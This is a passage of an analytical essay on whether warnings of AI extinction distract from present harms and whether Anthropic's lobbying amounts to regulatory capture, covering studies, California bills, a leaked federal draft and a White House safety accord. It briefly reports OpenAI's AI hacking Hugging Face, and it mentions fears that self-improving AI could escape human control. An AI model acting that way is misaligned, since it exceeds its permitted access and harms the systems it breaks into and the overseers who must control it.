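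Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy would be one funder among several. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. The Maurice Amado Foundation, one of the two other supporters that The Chronicle of Philanthropy had listed, gave $25,000. More than half came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money for donors whom the filings don't have to name, so the filings can't show how independent Horizon has become.

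Horizon has also become a funder. In 2023, Zwetsloot and Levine defended Horizon by pointing out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* now lists both among Horizon's recent grantees. Their programmes are older and may be quite independent of Horizon, but the grants make them a less useful comparison.

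### The distraction argument, step by step

Even complete control of a few Senate offices would matter little to Raji's argument unless it cost present harms some attention. In Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, seven philosophers and social scientists set out the distraction argument formally so that they could test it. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral referee. They reconstruct the argument like this:

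1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their bills at possible future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
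3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. That is more likely than investors putting in billions because of a warning. The explanation fits the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI less well, because some early backers shared the founders' beliefs about superintelligence.

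Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in the politics of most large industries. Tobacco and energy companies had influence even though they usually played down the danger of their products, so AI executives would evidently have influence without warning of extinction. The warnings could still add to that influence, because policymakers have an extra reason to consult an executive who warns of a danger that only a few experts understand.

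There is little evidence on either side about how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive publicly called the biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable". They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that hides risks is not using those risks as a distraction, but it could still warn about extinction in general while hiding faults in its own product, which is close to what the critics allege.

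The paper has better evidence on legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The veto shows that supporters of the catastrophic-risk bill failed to get it into law that year. It is weaker evidence of how much attention the issue took up, because the legislature had to spend time on the bill before Newsom could veto it.

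The second premise treats attention as fixed, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. They cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics in Google searches, and continued funding for AI ethics organisations, while extinction became a popular subject. However, interest in ethics might have grown faster without the competition, and nobody can observe whether it would have. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, since work on one kind of risk may do little for the other, but conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". This seems fair for the public debate as a whole, but Venkatasubramanian's narrower version is harder to dismiss because Congress has limited time.

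### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

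The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
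| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

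Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

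This is good evidence that a frightening headline does not stop people thinking about bias or job losses. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and treated the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

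The caution is right, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly. A committee chair who schedules a hearing on bioweapons, however, has one fewer morning for a hearing on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also saw five headlines only once, while a Senate office may have the same adviser for a year.

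Campaigners have their own reason to doubt that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. They work for advocacy and campaign groups, and they advise fellow campaigners to talk more about immediate harms.

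### What governments did

If talk of extinction diverted policymakers, the rules they made should show it. President Biden signed the main federal document on AI, an executive order, on 30 October 2023, within three weeks of Politico's article and at the height of the network's reported influence. The order required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, as the safety side wanted. Swoboda and colleagues note that it also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

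Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its protections against both bias and catastrophe. The bias protections ended because his administration wanted fewer AI rules of any kind, not because the protections against catastrophe had displaced them.

In the autumn of 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Within weeks he also signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide and adds protections for children. If the two subjects competed for legislators' attention, passing a law on catastrophic risk would probably have made it harder to pass one on chatbots that year. One state in one year can't rule out a trade-off, but it shows that a legislature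 can do both.

A subtler problem may be who gets to advise politicians. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the boundaries of a field affect whom politicians treat as its experts. If "AI safety" means only future catastrophes, a specialist in discrimination may not be consulted. They would define the field as all work on preventing harm from AI and include both kinds of researcher in policy talks. Raji did attend the Senate's AI forum in 2023, and civil rights groups held their own briefing at the Capitol that September, so the ethics side was not excluded. Raji complained that the other side had far more money and was better organised, and Politico's figures support that.

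By September 2026 the network did not control the White House. Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe a campaign by Trump's officials against effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown that Altman and Dario Amodei had just warned was needed. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, made a charge much like Politico's. The scholars and the officials both criticize the network, but the scholars want stricter rules for AI companies, which the administration wants to avoid.

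Congress was more receptive. That same month, House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on recent "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Raji had worried about this language of catastrophe. But 63% of Americans in a Politico poll that month saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so members of Congress had reason to raise the subject without prompting from a Horizon fellow.

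### Gebru's version in 2026

On 1 October 2026, soon after winning a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru dismissed the warnings again. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". She added that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture".

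Gebru's fear is nearly the reverse of Raji's in 2023. Raji expected strict licences that only the largest companies could obtain, while Gebru expects those companies to escape the law altogether. Either outcome would be regulatory capture, but the evidence would differ. Raji's claim needs a licensing law that keeps rivals out, and Gebru's needs a statute or ruling that shields AI companies from liability. Frightening the public is also a risky way to get that shield because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, it is likely to make voters and politicians demand more regulation now.

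Gebru's point about liability is stronger than her point about hype. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to describe the leading models as merely faulty, but a very capable system can still be unreliable in ways that hurt people. A court can hold its maker responsible for the harm without deciding whether AI will ever threaten human survival.

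## Anthropic's safety reputation and its lobbying

Anthropic is a good test of both Raji's fear and Gebru's because it asks for regulation, warns that AI could cause human extinction, and presents itself to customers, staff and investors as the careful lab. Its critics call this use of its reputation "safety branding".

### How to recognise capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest because companies influenced policymakers through an identifiable channel. This definition excludes bad laws that no company influenced, good laws that lobbyists helped to write, and failed attempts to get bad laws passed.

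In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that builds general-purpose models. The experts most often named four channels:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews): companies steer lawmakers towards some problems and away from others, and supply the standards by which everyone measures them.
- Advocacy (13): companies lobby and hold private meetings. Industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.
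- Academic capture (10): companies pay for research or promote particular researchers, whom policymakers then consult.
- Information management (9): companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, and choose what to release.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests how fear could make this worse. Lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public know they lack expertise, so they ask the dominant companies for it.

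Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one expert thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. These views support Gebru's fear more than Raji's, although in early 2024 the United States was not yet enforcing any law on general-purpose AI that a company could have captured.

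AI ethics scholars have since done their own study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). They sorted the tactics of AI companies and friendly governments into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the AI Accountability Lab, where several of the researchers work. One of the two most common categories was "Elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. This category is close to Gebru's complaint, but the most common excuses were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Warnings of extinction do not fit easily with these excuses, because they are arguments for regulation. Birhane and colleagues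 stress that they did not measure how much capture occurs.

Applying the test to Anthropic means comparing what a law required before and after the company asked for changes, and then asking who gained.

### Two California bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, offering support if he amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers liable after a catastrophe instead of suing them beforehand over poor precautions. It also wanted Wiener to drop the bill's proposed agency for frontier models.

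Wiener largely agreed. Under the August amendments, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity, but could no longer sue over negligent precautions before any harm occurred. The amendments also replaced the new agency with a board. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while OpenAI opposed it. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is more critical, saying that Anthropic refused to back the bill until legislators had "stripped out" key provisions.

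Anthropic's requests lowered its own obligations and those of every large rival compared with the original bill, but even the amended bill would have required more of them all than existing law did. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the amendments never produced a policy that could count as captured. They also fit Gebru's account badly, because Anthropic was asking for liability in place of supervision before harm occurs. Still, liability is a poor substitute when the harm is a catastrophe, because the victims cannot be fully compensated and the company may not have the money to pay them.

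Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that followed in 2025, before Newsom signed it. The law made voluntary practices mandatory for Anthropic and its large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had less to change than a company starting from nothing. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had said that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does so that competitors have to do it too. But Anthropic's main competitors had also published frameworks, and the law exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties.

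The better objection to SB 53 is that it took the place of a stronger law, since it is hard to argue that it left the public worse off than no law would have. It does not require outside audits, and it holds a developer to a framework that the developer writes and may rewrite, provided it publishes its reasons. Transparency rules may have become the standard partly because Anthropic preferred them, which would be agenda-setting, but Newsom's veto of the stronger bill is a simpler explanation.

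### The federal draft and the campaign money

The evidence against Anthropic is stronger at the federal level. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who himself fears an AI catastrophe, judged the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal called the Frontier Act. He found Anthropic's bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

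Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law, partly because Amodei's recent ideas about slowing frontier AI development were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. He is right, and a company that supplies the first text also decides where bargaining starts.

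The draft, which Congress did not pass, would have added federal duties and removed state ones for both Anthropic and its rivals. Whether it would have lowered their obligations overall depends on which state laws it would have displaced. Wei and colleagues list a poor federal law that overrides better state laws as one outcome of regulatory capture, so the draft is the clearest sign that Anthropic sought rules that could leave the public worse off.

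Anthropic's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $720,000 in 2024 to more than $3 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On the other side, Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg put tens of millions behind "industry-friendly policies". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Anthropic's support for regulation is unusual enough to deserve suspicion, but because AI money funds both sides, the sums alone don't show which companies, if any, have captured policy.

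### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of promises about how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. From 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if other labs continued. It argued that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind while barely reducing the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser promises speed up development and faster development pressures every lab to loosen its promises again.

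Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected instead that the policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to current failures, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People had already used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. In her view, Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served it, to show it was "open for business".

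The change lowered only Anthropic's own obligations. It was not regulatory capture, because no government policy changed, but it is good evidence for the scholars' wider point about self-regulation. Anthropic may have had a sensible reason for breaking its promise, but the public had no way to make the company keep it.

### Self-policing at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies met President Trump and agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, undergo independent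 assessments, and have an independent board committee review reports on the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The government announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". Two days later Gebru told Democracy Now! that the labs were lobbying for self-policing to avoid liability under existing law. Trump had described the self-policing in nearly the same words.

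The second half has less support. The reported terms don't shield companies from lawsuits. OpenAI was already facing a class action under California's computer fraud law after its AI hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. It would have had less reason to warn them if it had escaped existing law. Companies could gain some protection if a court or Congress made compliance with the accord a defence.

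The accord comes closer to meeting the test for capture than the California laws do. Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, so the industry clearly influenced it. Whether the public lost out depends on the alternative. Independent audits are better than no audits, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, called the framework "in many ways a positive step". A binding law would have been better, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said agreement on one had been "elusive", and Trump opposed federal legislation. Amodei had asked for a slowdown that month and did not get it, so he was not solely responsible for the accord's weakness.

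### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems) "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people should reject its attempt to gather power "in the name of the greater good".

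The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, also led this one, though its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that it had "joined" the coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

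Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out the centre's three charges. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while selling it to investors as a core advantage. The Future of Life Institute points to public evidence of both. It quotes Amodei as writing in September that such work "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and cites a share filing in which Anthropic said its model was writing over 90% of its code. Anthropic has long defended building technology it considers dangerous by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful labs should be at the front. That argument explains why Anthropic competes, but it doesn't explain why the company should advertise its lead.

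The centre's charge about the scaling policy is also accurate, except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic announced the change. Its remaining charge is that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. This fits Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, but the centre omits the company's endorsement of SB 53.

The signatories are an unusual mix. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence and has long worked on the harms of AI in use, also signed. So did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that AI will kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement as "Beff Jezos". Other signatories include Steven Pinker and three Fields Medal winners. The names displayed on the site do not include Gebru or Bender.

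All of them signed a complaint about power and candour. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said they all feared a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That fear doesn't depend on AI being likely to cause extinction. It is also the part of Torres's critique that depends least on how the TESCREAL ideologies are historically related.

The signatories don't share a policy. Soares wants the AI race to stop, and Verdon wants it to go faster. Hendrycks's centre takes "self-serving regulation" to mean safety rules that Anthropic has weakened, while an accelerationist is more likely to read it as rules that burden Anthropic's smaller rivals. A law that satisfied one group would probably anger the other, so the length of the list is evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree about what it did wrong. Some signatories also have competing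 interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI.

### David Sacks's version of the charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Gebru could have used the same words, but she objects that the companies end up with too little regulation, while Sacks objected that frightening people produces too much.

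His argument is a version of an older free-market one known as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, bootleggers want the same ban because it brings them customers, and together they get it passed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. Anthropic's critics suspect the company of having both motives, moral concern and commercial interest.

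Amodei answered Sacks that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that start-ups are among Anthropic's customers. That is a good answer on SB 53, at least. The leaked federal draft also counts against Sacks, since a company trying to multiply state laws would be unlikely to write a bill that overrides them. But the draft helps the scholars' case too, because they fear losing those laws.

### Whether Anthropic means it

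Some of Anthropic's warnings are poor advertising. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, took the fear behind the resignation seriously. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he thought the company was doing what it could but saw no clear sign that it would solve alignment, which means getting AI to do what its makers intend. Anthropic had said much the same about alignment in March 2023, long before it had shares to sell. These statements, together with Amodei's work on AI accidents before Anthropic existed, make it hard to believe that the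 company's leaders invented the danger.

Even if Anthropic is sincere about safety, its influence on policy can still be a concern, and the company has not always been open. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes concealed clauses in severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Anthropic backed away from them only after OpenAI was publicly criticised for a similar practice. Such clauses control information in the way Wei and colleagues describe, because former employees are among the few outsiders who could tell a regulator what a lab's safety work is like.

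The best evidence against simple capture came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its AI to make decisions to kill without human oversight. The label also threatened its business with other military contractors. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) called Anthropic's limits "modest" and the government's response an attempt to destroy the company. An agency under Anthropic's control would not have done this, and a company that used safety purely as a brand could easily have avoided the dispute. But the Pentagon does not write AI safety law, so Anthropic could lose to it in February and still help draft the White House standards in September.
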